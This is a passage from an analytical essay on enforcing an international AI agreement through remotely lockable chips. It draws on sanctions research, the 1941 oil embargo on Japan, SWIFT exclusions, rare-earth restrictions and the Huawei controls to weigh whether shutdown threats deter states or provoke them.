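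Secret chip factories are a much smaller problem for now. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody can build a hidden factory capable of making frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. The factory would need ASML's lithography machines, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips use. If inspectors track every new chip from these known suppliers, they need to find the hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A known factory that under-reports its output would be a more realistic danger, so Aarne and Petrie want inspectors and cameras on the production lines.

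None of this gives a single value for d. A state hiding 100,000 chips for a year would probably face a chance of detection well above the 0.44 in the example, while a state hiding 1,000 might not. The chance of catching forbidden work inside a declared data centre may also be low at first. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that outsiders can see in broad terms how a state invests in computing but cannot reliably tell what its chips compute. They think states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations after about five years of serious effort, but not today.

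### What closer inspection costs

Members could raise d by allowing inspectors into more places, but inspections can also endanger the security of the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare mainly because often no monitoring arrangement can reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security.

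In the worked example, suppose that intrusive inspections raise d from 0.35 to 0.50 but also expose a member's secrets, which lowers its payoff by 0.25 whether it complies or cheats. Staying is then worth 0.75, cheating 0.70 and leaving 0.80. The inspections stop the state from cheating, but it now prefers to leave openly, even though it will lose its licensed chips.

AI chips are likely to make this trade-off severe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates such agreements, because states want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. Inspectors can count missile silos from above, but to tell a forbidden training run from a bank's fraud detection, they need information about what the chips are doing. Collecting it could expose secrets, since nearby chips may be processing military intelligence.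 Chips that could prove compliance without disclosing their work would ease the problem at declared sites, but they would not help a state prove that it had no undeclared ones.

### The value of a warning

When a state withdraws openly, the other members know who is leaving and when, so they can prepare before it has gained much. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, five months of undetected cheating used up more than half of the response window. A state that has left openly may also be easier to readmit. Helfer notes that several Soviet allies quit the World Health Organization and UNESCO in the 1950s and returned within a few years. But if the other members discover one secret data centre, Aarne and Petrie expect them to wonder how many more there are.

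The value of the warning depends on how the members use it. North Korea withdrew publicly in 2003 and still had a nuclear weapon within four years. But if a secret violation harms the other members three times as much as an open withdrawal, a shutdown threat benefits them only if fewer than one in three of the states that would otherwise have left cheat instead. Members with poor monitoring might therefore do better with a mild exit penalty, perhaps letting licences continue through the notice period. They could make the penalty harsher as they got better at finding hidden chips.

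They could also make the penalty for a discovered violation much heavier than the penalty for leaving. States already punish open withdrawal lightly. Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that a leaver's former partners ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. A full shutdown would be a far heavier penalty, so if an agreement imposed one on leavers and cheats alike, a state would have little reason to warn the others by leaving openly.

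## What sanctions and embargoes show about threatened and actual cut-offs

Governments have often tried to change another country's policies by cutting off its trade, credit or fuel, or by threatening to. These cases are the largest body of evidence on whether the threat of a cut-off restrains a government or provokes it, though none involved chips that stop working when a licence runs out, and few involved a state leaving a treaty.

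### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), is the usual starting point, and its collection has grown to 174 cases. In an earlier edition, which covered the years up to 1990, they judged that sanctions had worked about 34% of the time, and only 24% after 1973.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he accepted only five of the 40 cases the study counted as successes. In 18 of the others, he argued, the direct or indirect use of force had decided the outcome, and in eight the target never made the concession. Six more were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions. That left a success rate of about 5%.

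If Pape is right, a cut-off alone almost never changes a government's mind, which weakens the deterrence view. The eighteen cases that ended in force don't necessarily support the escalation view, because a serious dispute can lead to both sanctions and fighting without one causing the other.

A more basic problem with both counts is that they can easily miss threats that worked. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a government that would rather give way than suffer them has good reason to do so as soon as it believes the threat. The other side then never imposes them, and the sanctions that do begin are often those whose threat has already failed. Only five of the 116 cases in the 1990 edition ended at the threat stage, and the study coded four of those five as complete successes.

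### Threats that did not have to be carried out

In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for the missing cases in disputes where American law requires officials to announce their threats. The 195 cases concern trade barriers, labour rights and environmental rules. He counted a case as a success only if the target carried out a significant concession, rather than just promising one.

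| American aim | Cases | Success rate where the dispute ended at the threat | Success rate where sanctions began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Better labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The United States imposed sanctions in only 60 of these cases and got its way in 25 of them. A study of only those 60 would miss the other 90 successes, more than three quarters of the total.

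The comparison between 67% and 42% overstates how well threats work, however, because the 67% leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. If all 195 cases began with a threat, the threat alone succeeded in 90 of them, or 46%. Sanctions then succeeded in 42% of the cases where the United States went on to impose them. So threats were only slightly more likely to work than the sanctions that followed, and they account for most of the successes because they were tried first.

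For remote shutdown, this pattern gives some support to both main positions. If the threat restrained many states, its success would attract little notice because their chips would keep running. The key holder would mostly shut down chips in states that had expected the shutdown and left the agreement anyway. Those states would also be the most likely to have bought unlicensed chips or planned retaliation.

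Evidence from disputes over matters such as tuna nets may not apply to superintelligence, since Pape has argued that states resist harder when their security is at stake. Drezner replies that higher stakes would make both threats and sanctions less likely to succeed, but that successes would still tend to come early. He also gives examples from security policy. In 1990, the first Bush administration linked a trade agreement to Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to intervene militarily in Lithuania, and in 2001 a threat to withdraw American aid led Yugoslavia to arrest Slobodan Milošević.

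But Drezner's own theory is less encouraging about rivals. When two states expect to quarrel again, each fears that a concession now will weaken it next time. If the demand is also hard to divide, the theory predicts that sanctions will begin and then drag on in deadlock. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) describes the effect as paradoxical because states that expect frequent conflict are also more willing to use coercion. The United States and China expect further quarrels, though they could divide the demand by adding locks to their chips in small steps.

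*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a much larger dataset that includes security disputes. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 involved only threats. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. It is 27% if the target must give way at least partly and cases with unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the unknown cases are left out.

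Under the broader definition, 262 of the threat-only cases succeeded (46%), as did 314 of the cases in which sanctions were imposed (37%). This gap is much smaller than the one in Drezner's data. More than half of the successes came only after the target had felt some of the damage, so an actual shutdown might still bring a state back into the agreement. Speed is a problem, though, because about half of all cases lasted more than a year, and the response windows in Gan's model of a monitored pause were mostly shorter than that.

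Two other findings favour deterrence. Sanctions by several states succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by a single state, although states may find it easier to unite when sanctions are already likely to succeed. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites research using the same dataset, which found that threats of severe costs worked far better than threats of milder ones. Losing most of its AI computing power would be a severe cost for almost any state.

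None of these numbers directly measures whether the threat of shutdown would keep a country in an AI agreement. Most sanctions are meant to make a government stop something it is already doing, whereas this threat is meant to prevent it from leaving. Morgan and colleagues deliberately exclude most preventive threats from their dataset. For instance, American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or explodes a nuclear device, but a country enters the dataset only if it breaks the rule. Counting every country that obeyed would make threats look far more effective than they are, since most never wanted to break the rule, but leaving them all out hides any that wanted to and decided against it.

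### From an asset freeze to an oil embargo

The American oil embargo against Japan in 1941 is the best-known case of a cut-off that ended in war. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army War College, reports that Japan imported 90% of its oil and got 75 to 80% of those imports from the United States, even though it had been fighting in China since 1937 and was allied with Germany and Italy. The only other convenient source large enough was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

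From 1940 the United States gradually restricted exports of aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel, copper and other materials to Japan, but not ordinary oil. President Roosevelt thought that cutting off oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. Japan tried to negotiate for oil from the Indies, but the talks collapsed on 17 June 1941, according to Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025). On 2 July, Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina, a French colony within reach of the Indies and British Malaya. In approving this policy, they accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

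Roosevelt made one more attempt to keep Japan out of Indochina. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941) records that on 24 July he told the Japanese ambassador that the United States had kept selling Japan oil for two years so as not to give it a reason to seize the Indies. If Japan stayed out of Indochina or withdrew, Roosevelt would try to have the other powers declare the colony neutral, like Switzerland, and Japan could buy food and raw materials there freely. The ambassador thought Tokyo would find it very difficult to reverse course without losing face.

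On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. After that, a Japanese importer needed both an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the money. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and to tighten the "noose" now and then. According to the United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil*, his order of 1 August banned exports of aviation-grade fuel but allowed other petroleum up to the usual pre-war quantities.

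The officials who controlled the licences went further. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, they were a committee of three dominated by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who wanted a complete cut-off. That August, while Roosevelt was meeting Churchill off Newfoundland and the Secretary of State was on holiday, Acheson and his allies at the Treasury refused every Japanese request. When Roosevelt found out, he left the embargo in place, perhaps because reversing it would have looked like a retreat.

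An operating licence could fail in much the same way. Roosevelt had chosen a limited measure, but subordinates turned it into a complete cut-off by approving nothing. Restoring the oil would then have required a visible concession. A key holder's government could find itself in the same position after a few officials had delayed a batch of renewals.

Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate, not a bureaucratic accident. On this account, it grew out of a US policy, begun soon after the First World War, of cultivating Japan's dependence on American oil. If so, the case is more a warning about how a rival might use dependence it had built up over decades than about careless administration.

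### The reasoning in Tokyo

Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade. Its oil stock would last 18 to 24 months with normal use, and less if it launched a major offensive. On 6 September the head of the national planning board told a conference attended by the Emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict civilian rationing.

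Japan's position at sea was also getting worse. Its navy had about 70% of the American tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The commitment problem makes an early war attractive to a declining power in these conditions. Few Japanese leaders thought they could win a long war. They hoped to seize the resources of Southeast Asia quickly, fortify the Pacific islands and inflict such heavy losses that the Americans would settle.

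Giving in did not look safe either. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina before normal trade resumed. A paper prepared for the September conference predicted that if Japan made concessions, the Americans would only arm further and demand more. Some in Tokyo feared losing Manchuria, and even Korea. The American threat was very believable, but Japan had little reason to think that complying would end the pressure.

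In early November Japan's leaders set a deadline of 30 November for diplomacy. Japan's ambassador in Washington proposed returning to the situation before Japan occupied southern Indochina and the United States imposed the embargo. The heads of the American army and navy favoured the idea because it would give them more time. The two governments never reached such a deal, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

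### Whether the embargo caused the war or hastened it

Record argues that the embargo provoked Japan instead of restraining it, and quotes the political scientist Bruce Russett's view that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. But Record also thinks that Japan's ambitions had probably made war with the United States inevitable by the end of 1941.

The order of events suggests that the embargo hastened a war that was already likely. Japan decided to move south, accepting the risk of war, more than three weeks before the freeze. But it did so after a year of tightening sanctions, when it had good reason to fear that oil would be next. The expected cut-off may therefore have contributed to the move south, and the actual cut-off then set a deadline for Japan to fight or submit.

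Washington's aims also make the embargo harder to judge. The historian Akira Iriye, interviewed by Laurence Rees in *American reaction*, thinks the United States took a hard line partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Japan did not attack, but its leaders had already postponed the attack on 2 July, so the embargo did little to prevent it.

The case supports the escalation view, because Japan feared a cut-off before it came and went to war afterwards. It is weaker evidence against a threat that nobody carries out. While the oil flowed, Japan had something to lose by attacking the Indies, and it did not attack them. Once the oil stopped, the United States had no comparable economic threat left, and Japan could get its oil back peacefully only by giving up much of its empire. A state that left an AI agreement might face a much smaller demand, such as returning to terms it had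 once accepted, if the key holder added no new ones.

### Blockade, self-sufficiency and conquest

Other states besides Japan prepared for a cut-off. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder traces the fear of sanctions to the Allied blockade in the First World War, which contributed to 300,000 to 400,000 deaths in Central Europe and 500,000 in the Ottoman Empire. Farrell (2022), reviewing the book in *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*, writes that Mulder doubts the blockade decided the war. But most people at the time believed it had, and that belief shaped what both sides did next.

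The victors made the threat of blockade part of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the war. Article 16 of its covenant required members to cut off all trade and finance immediately with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. This is perhaps the nearest historical equivalent to a treaty that stops a violator's chips. Sometimes the threat alone worked. In the 1920s it kept Yugoslavia from going to war with Albania, and it kept Greece from taking military action against Bulgaria. In a talk at the Hoover Institution, Mulder adds that a threat to Spain's oil supply in 1940 helped to hold Franco back.

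Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* points out that these were all fairly weak states. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, 52 of the League's 58 members imposed sanctions on it. They expected the summer rains to slow the Italian army while Italy's economy ran short of foreign currency, but Italy used chemical weapons and won too quickly. Britain and France did not dare to go further, and the United States, which had never joined the League, stayed neutral.

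Italy, Germany and Japan concluded that they should become harder to blockade. Germany put "raw materials freedom" and "blockade resilience" at the centre of its four-year economic plan. A country without enough oil, metal or farmland could become self-sufficient only by taking them from another country, so the desire to be safe from sanctions became a reason for conquest. Mulder counts fear of blockade among Hitler's reasons for invading Poland in 1939. These governments had many other motives for expansion, and nobody can say how much less aggressive they would have been without the threat of sanctions.

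Mulder's history therefore supports deterrence when the target is small and escalation when it is a great power. The great-power cases matter more here, since the United States and China would lead any serious AI agreement. The third position also gets some support, because Mulder thinks the League could have sent Ethiopia the resources to defend itself, instead of only denying them to Italy. Members of an AI agreement could respond to a withdrawal by strengthening the states it endangered, which requires no power over anyone's chips.

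As Snyder (2015) explains in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, one school holds that trade makes war too expensive, and another that it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the outcome depends on whether states expect trade to continue. A state that does has a reason to stay at peace, while one that expects a cut-off sees its dependence as a danger and may fight to escape it.

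The same chip lock could therefore deter or provoke, depending on how confident a loyal member is of getting its next licence. Small annual risks add up over the time it takes to replace hardware. If a government puts the chance of a wrongful shutdown at 1% a year, its chance of avoiding one for four years is 96%. At 20% a year, that chance falls to 41%, and buying other chips looks like a sensible precaution.

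Monteiro and Debs object that Copeland does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system, which makes the theory hard to test. The criticism is fair because a historian can always find gloomy expectations before a war. An AI agreement would at least leave some evidence, such as how many keys a licence needs and how often key holders have refused a licence.

Trade in general has only a modest record as a deterrent to war. *Desperate Measures* (2020) reports that most studies find some pacifying effect between trading partners, but that scholars dispute this because countries at war often keep trading with each other. Licensed chips might deter more strongly, because a key holder would be unlikely to keep signing licences for an enemy.

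### Where chips resemble oil, and where they do not

Oil and AI chips both come from few suppliers, and a stock of either runs down without new deliveries. Japan's oil would have lasted up to two years, and AI chips take perhaps four years to fall behind the frontier. The closest parallel to the oil embargo on Japan is therefore a halt to new chip sales. The target keeps what it has but can see roughly when it will become too weak, so it has time to prepare a response and a reason to act soon.

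A lapsed operating licence takes effect much faster than an oil cut-off. After the freeze, Japan's leaders debated for months while their ships ran on stored fuel, and then used that fuel to fight a war. A state whose chips stopped within days or weeks could wait and then fight only if it had stockpiled licences or kept its armed forces on unlicensed chips. War after a shutdown is therefore less practical, but a state that expects a shutdown has more reason than Japan had to act beforehand.

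The biggest difference is probably that conquest would not quickly replace the lost chips. Japan could capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and use the oil, but a state that captured a chip factory would still need foreign machines, spare parts and skilled staff to run it, and the defenders might wreck it first. Even a working factory would take months to replace a large stock of chips, so the state would lack one of Japan's main motives for war.

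Nuclear weapons also make attacking a major key holder far more dangerous than attacking Pearl Harbor seemed to its planners. Japan's leaders hoped for a limited war far from home, whereas a government that attacked a nuclear power would risk its own cities almost at once. Still, expected defeat did not deter Japan in 1941. Acheson thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Many of Japan's leaders knew their chances in a long war were poor, but they thought submitting would cost them their place as a great power.

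## How states respond when dependence is used against them

In 1941 Japan depended on the United States for oil. States today also depend on networks that carry payments, data and parts, and a government that controls the centre of a network can cut off users worldwide. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this *weaponized interdependence*. They expected states that were cut off, or feared they might be, to look for ways to escape their dependence. Several states have done so since 2010, and their progress gives some idea of how quickly a state could stop relying on licensed chips.

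### How a network gets a centre

A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New members usually connect to nodes that already have many ties, because this gives them the most partners, so a few hubs eventually handle most of the traffic. After that, a user can hardly leave alone, because it would lose its connections to everyone who stayed. Companies built most of these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discovered that they could use them against other states.

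SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is the standard example. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, describe how the bank now called Citibank tried in the 1970s to make other banks use its messaging system. European banks feared an American monopoly, and in 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative in Belgium. The banks avoided depending on one American firm, but nearly all of them came to depend on SWIFT, which by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

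A state that controls a hub can watch the traffic through it. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly demanded SWIFT's records, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a copy of them in Virginia. A state that controls a hub can also deny others access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*.

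A state can use either power only if it has legal authority over the hub and an office able to exercise that authority. The United States has a Treasury office that specialises in financial sanctions. The European Union has SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but no comparable office, and its members must agree unanimously on sanctions. The United States could also watch much of the world's internet traffic, but it had few legal means to make its technology companies cut other countries off, and several presidents thought an open internet served American interests.

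Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage a government gets from its position in a network. A government can have this advantage without cutting anyone off, so those who depend on AI chips may worry about a remote shutdown switch even if nobody has used it.

### Control inside equipment the target owns

Kellerman treats remote shutdown as a case of weaponized interdependence, because Nvidia has between 70% and 95% of the market for AI chip design. With a chip lock, the key holder would learn from each licence request that a particular chip was still in use, and could stop the chip by refusing the request. The office that holds the signing key would be the institution needed to exercise both powers.

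In a later essay that Kellerman quotes, Farrell and Newman extend their argument to equipment a customer already owns, such as F-35 fighters that rely on American support. An operating licence would make this kind of dependence explicit and much faster to exploit.

Remote shutdown would also differ from control over a network. A country expelled from SWIFT keeps its money and factories, and can look for another way to pay. The owner of a locked chip cannot turn to a friendlier signer unless the chip was designed to accept that signer's signatures. Fewer people could also obstruct the cut-off. SWIFT refused to remove Myanmar's banks in 2004 and objected to proposals to exclude Russia in 2014, because it wanted to remain neutral. A government that signed the licences itself would not need the cooperation of a company like SWIFT.

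Locked chips, however, are easier to escape than SWIFT in two ways. A bank gains little from a new payment network until other banks join, but an unlocked chip works whatever chips other states buy, although software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted. A state can therefore replace its chips one batch at a time without persuading others to follow. Its engineers also have physical access to the locks, whereas Iran's engineers could do nothing to SWIFT's computers in Europe and America.

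### Iran's two exclusions from SWIFT

In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving a list of Iranian banks, including the central bank. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the talks over its nuclear programme. Iran accepted limits on that programme in 2015, and SWIFT reconnected the banks in 2016. The cut-off probably contributed to the deal, though Iran was also under an oil embargo and many other sanctions.

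Iran gained less than it had hoped because, as the Government of Canada's *Iran in the Era of Financial War* explains, many foreign banks had come to see any link to Iran as a liability. Then the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks that Washington had blacklisted again. SWIFT disconnected them, although European law did not require it to. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreed limits on enriching uranium. Iran had made the concession and still lost its access, and a state with licensed chips would fear the same outcome.

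Iran replaced European goods more successfully than it replaced its access to foreign banks. Batmanghelidj finds that Iranian industrial productivity stayed stable while European exports to the country fell, because manufacturers found substitutes for European inputs. *Saddled with SWIFT* (2024) argues that China did little to relieve Iran's financial isolation. Iranian income per person fell by about 14% in 2018 and 2019 under all the American sanctions combined.

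In 2019 France, Germany and Britain founded INSTEX, a clearing house meant to let European and Iranian firms trade without sending money through SWIFT. It completed its first transaction, for medical equipment, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023 after hardly any further use.

### Payment systems in Russia and China

Russia started work on a substitute for SWIFT eight years before it needed one. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Parliament called for it to be excluded from SWIFT. Russia kept its access, but its central bank began testing its own messaging system, SPFS, that year and had it fully working in 2017. By 2021 SPFS carried about a fifth of Russia's domestic transfers.

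Most foreign banks that joined SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, did so only after SWIFT began cutting off Russian banks. SWIFT disconnected seven in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and three more in June. That spring, the head of Russia's central bank said SPFS had 52 foreign users, according to the state news agency TASS. TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia's Financial Messaging System* reports 177 foreign users by the end of 2024. Despite this rapid growth, SPFS still had only 584 Russian and foreign users, compared with more than 11,000 for SWIFT.

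Russia got much further at home, where it did not need foreign partners. The Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025) reports 400.6 million cards from the national Mir system, through which Russians made about two thirds of their card transactions by value.

The exclusion still reduced Russia's trade, though Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei use records of individual Russian shipments to separate the effect of financial sanctions from that of trade bans. They estimate that the first round of disconnections reduced Russia's imports from the European Union and the United States by 24% and its exports to them by 19%, and that the second round reduced imports by a further 37% and exports by a further 17%. Chinese exports to Russia fell by less than 5% after the first round, and greater use of China's currency,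 the renminbi, weakened the effect on trade with non-Western countries.

China's payment system, CIPS, is often described as part of the same backlash. IESE Insight, from a Spanish business school, dates the project to 2012, just after Iran's exclusion. But Cipriani and colleagues say its purpose is to promote the renminbi in trade and finance, which China would have had reason to do anyway. CIPS opened in 2015 and handled about 80 trillion yuan in 2021. It handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24.5 trillion) in 2024, according to Light's *Turning Chinese* (2025).

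Even so, CIPS does not yet remove this dependence completely. It had 1,791 participating institutions in early 2026, but it still uses SWIFT to send the messages for many of its payments (FXC Intelligence, 2026). The renminbi accounts for less than 3% of the payments that SWIFT tracks, compared with 51% for the dollar.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with two of its coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands. Chinese shipments to Japan of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products, then stalled for about two months. China denied that it had imposed an embargo, and some scholars doubt that it did, since it had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. Japan released the captain within three weeks but kept the islands, and in 2012 its government bought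 three of them from their private owner.

Japan set aside about ¥100 billion, then about $1.2 billion, for new rare-earth mines, recycling and methods that needed less of the metals. A state agency and a trading company also put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining firm. Over roughly a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%.

Elsewhere the effort faded when prices fell. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. As of December 2026, China still refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

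China used the same dependence again in April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States. It began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained Chinese material. This time the target changed its conduct. In a truce that autumn, the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended its October measures for a year.

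AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the expiring suspension by only two months. The April licensing requirements stayed in force throughout. Of the cases here, this arrangement most resembles an expiring operating licence, because each short extension spares buyers the new controls but leaves them aware that the next extension may not come.

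The search for other suppliers is now better funded, but still slow. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns Molycorp's former mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years so that another price collapse would not ruin it. MP planned to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. Lynas became the first commercial producer of separated dysprosium outside China only in May 2025, almost fifteen years after the first supply scare.

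### Huawei after the American controls

ZTE, which makes telecommunications equipment, was the first Chinese company to face a cut-off of this kind. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from supplying it, because ZTE had made false statements about how it had dealt with illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks. To get the ban lifted that July, it paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The ban succeeded in making ZTE comply, but Farrell and Newman think it also led China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and look for substitutes.

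Huawei, a much larger company, was harder to coerce. American officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment for spying. Kellerman recounts that in August 2020 the United States told foreign chipmakers they would lose access to American software and tools if they kept supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries the following month. Huawei had stockpiled chips, but its revenue still fell 29% in 2021, after it sold its cheaper phone brand.

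Three years after the cut-off, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. SMIC used foreign equipment and a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the 5-nanometre one that Huawei had lost access to. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was nearly back to its 2020 level.

Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government gave the United States the reassurance it wanted. But the controls did help Washington by making Huawei a less dependable supplier. Britain had allowed the company a limited role in its 5G network in January 2020, but that July it banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment and ordered existing equipment removed by 2027.

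It is hard to say how much of China's chip industry exists because of these controls. China created its national chip investment fund in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times as much as the first. The controls probably made an existing ambition more urgent and gave Chinese firms a reason to buy domestic chips they would once have rejected as inferior.

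### What makes the backlash strong or weak

| Target | Time to a usable substitute | How complete it was | Target's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (SWIFT) | Never found one for most foreign payments | Good for industrial goods, poor for banking | Accepted nuclear limits, then exceeded them after the US left the deal |
| Russia (SWIFT) | 3 years, before the cut-off | Good at home, limited abroad | Continued the war |
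| Japan (rare earths, 2010) | About 10 years | Reduced dependence by roughly a third | Released the captain, kept the islands |
| United States (rare earths, 2025) | Still building | Little so far for heavy rare earths | Suspended an export rule |
| Huawei (chips) | 3 years | A generation behind, on foreign machines | No major concession |

Every target looked for substitutes, but some succeeded far more than others. The most obvious reason is that some substitutes already existed. Iranian factories could buy parts from other countries, and Russian firms could trade in renminbi. When the substitute required a new industry, as with rare earths, even rich countries needed a decade or more. Chips are more like rare earths, unless the state already has manufacturers like SMIC. A state without them might resent a chip lock just as much but be unable to do anything about it.

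Repeated use also persuades companies that the danger will last. Most buyers went back to cheap Chinese rare earths after the 2010 scare passed, but after 2025 the American government was willing to guarantee prices for ten years. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that overusing economic leverage could erode the foundations of American power. A key holder that withheld licences in one dispute after another would give buyers more reason to choose its competitors' chips.

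A measure that many states fear gives them a reason to share the cost of escaping it. Iran alone could not support an alternative to SWIFT. Cipriani and colleagues count 257 sets of sanctions imposed in the 2010s, compared with 52 in the 1950s, so a new payment system now has many more potential customers. China's 2025 licence requirements likewise caused shortages for European and Indian carmakers, who had no part in the tariff dispute. One chip factory could supply every state that feared a shutdown.

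How allies react may be the most important condition. Farrell and Newman agree with Drezner's earlier argument that American control over financial networks is most likely to end if allies abandon them, because allies control some of the hubs and have the means to build others. This applies even more to chips. A state that wants unlocked chips needs lithography machines or a manufacturer. The leading lithography machines are Dutch, and the leading manufacturer is Taiwanese. If the Netherlands and Taiwan began to fear the lock themselves, they might supply what such a state needs.

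INSTEX shows that allied anger alone is not enough to overcome dependence. Three of Europe's largest economies supported INSTEX, but companies had far more business to lose in the United States than they could gain in Iran.

These conditions come from a few cases where they often occurred together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Russia, for example, had a large economy, years of warning and a willing partner in China.

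### Whether the backlash is overstated

Cipriani and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives to SWIFT has been especially successful. Farrell and Newman's theory partly predicts this, since hubs are hard to displace once everyone uses them. But the theory also implies that abuse of a hub gives its users a reason to leave. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay until the costs of remaining exceed the benefits, but they do not say when that will happen.

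But a substitute can matter long before it replaces the original. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the builders of rival payment systems may for now only want a backup. Russia's backups, together with the renminbi, helped keep the damage bearable, though they did not prevent it. A state with licensed chips would need even less of a substitute. In the earlier model of withdrawal, where winning the AI race was worth twice as much as staying in the agreement, the threat of shutdown failed completely if the state had enough other chips to keep its chance of winning above 0.56. Those chips could be enough even if they were worse than Nvidia's and no other country wanted to buy them.

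However, three to fifteen years is a long time in AI. A lock that kept a state in an agreement for the three years Huawei needed might cover the most important period. The critics are probably right that dependence outlasts the first attempt to exploit it, but a treaty meant to last decades could not rely on that dependence.

### Whether consent would reduce the backlash

In nearly all these cases, one state or a group of allies imposed the cut-off on a target that had never agreed to it. A member of an AI agreement might resent the locks less, because it would have accepted them in return for similar limits on its rivals. The evidence that consent reduces resentment is thin and mostly indirect.

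In 2006, newspapers revealed that the United States had been secretly searching SWIFT's records, and European authorities objected that the programme might violate their privacy laws. The following year, the two sides agreed that the United States would use the data only against terrorism, keep it for no more than five years and let European officials monitor the programme. These terms and a share of the intelligence made the surveillance acceptable to European authorities, and the European Commission later called the programme an important and efficient tool.

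Iran's two exclusions support the same conclusion. No European government built a way around the 2012 exclusion, which Europe and the United States imposed together, but Europe responded with INSTEX when the United States acted alone in 2018. This comparison concerns the consent of allies, however, not of the target. Farrell and Newman also quote a French parliamentary report which warned that Europe's acceptance of American financial power depended on the United States not abusing it.

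The nuclear deal itself is closer to a direct test. In 2015 Iran accepted a "snapback" clause, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would restore the old United Nations sanctions after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The penalty would therefore take effect by default, as when a licence expires, and any permanent member could veto an attempt to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran called the move illegitimate, and Russia and China, which had also signed the deal, sided with Iran.

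Iran had consented to the penalty in advance but plainly did not accept it when it was imposed. By then the United States had abandoned the deal and bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so Iran could argue that the deal no longer existed. A state facing a chip shutdown would probably make the same argument if the other members had broken their own promises first.

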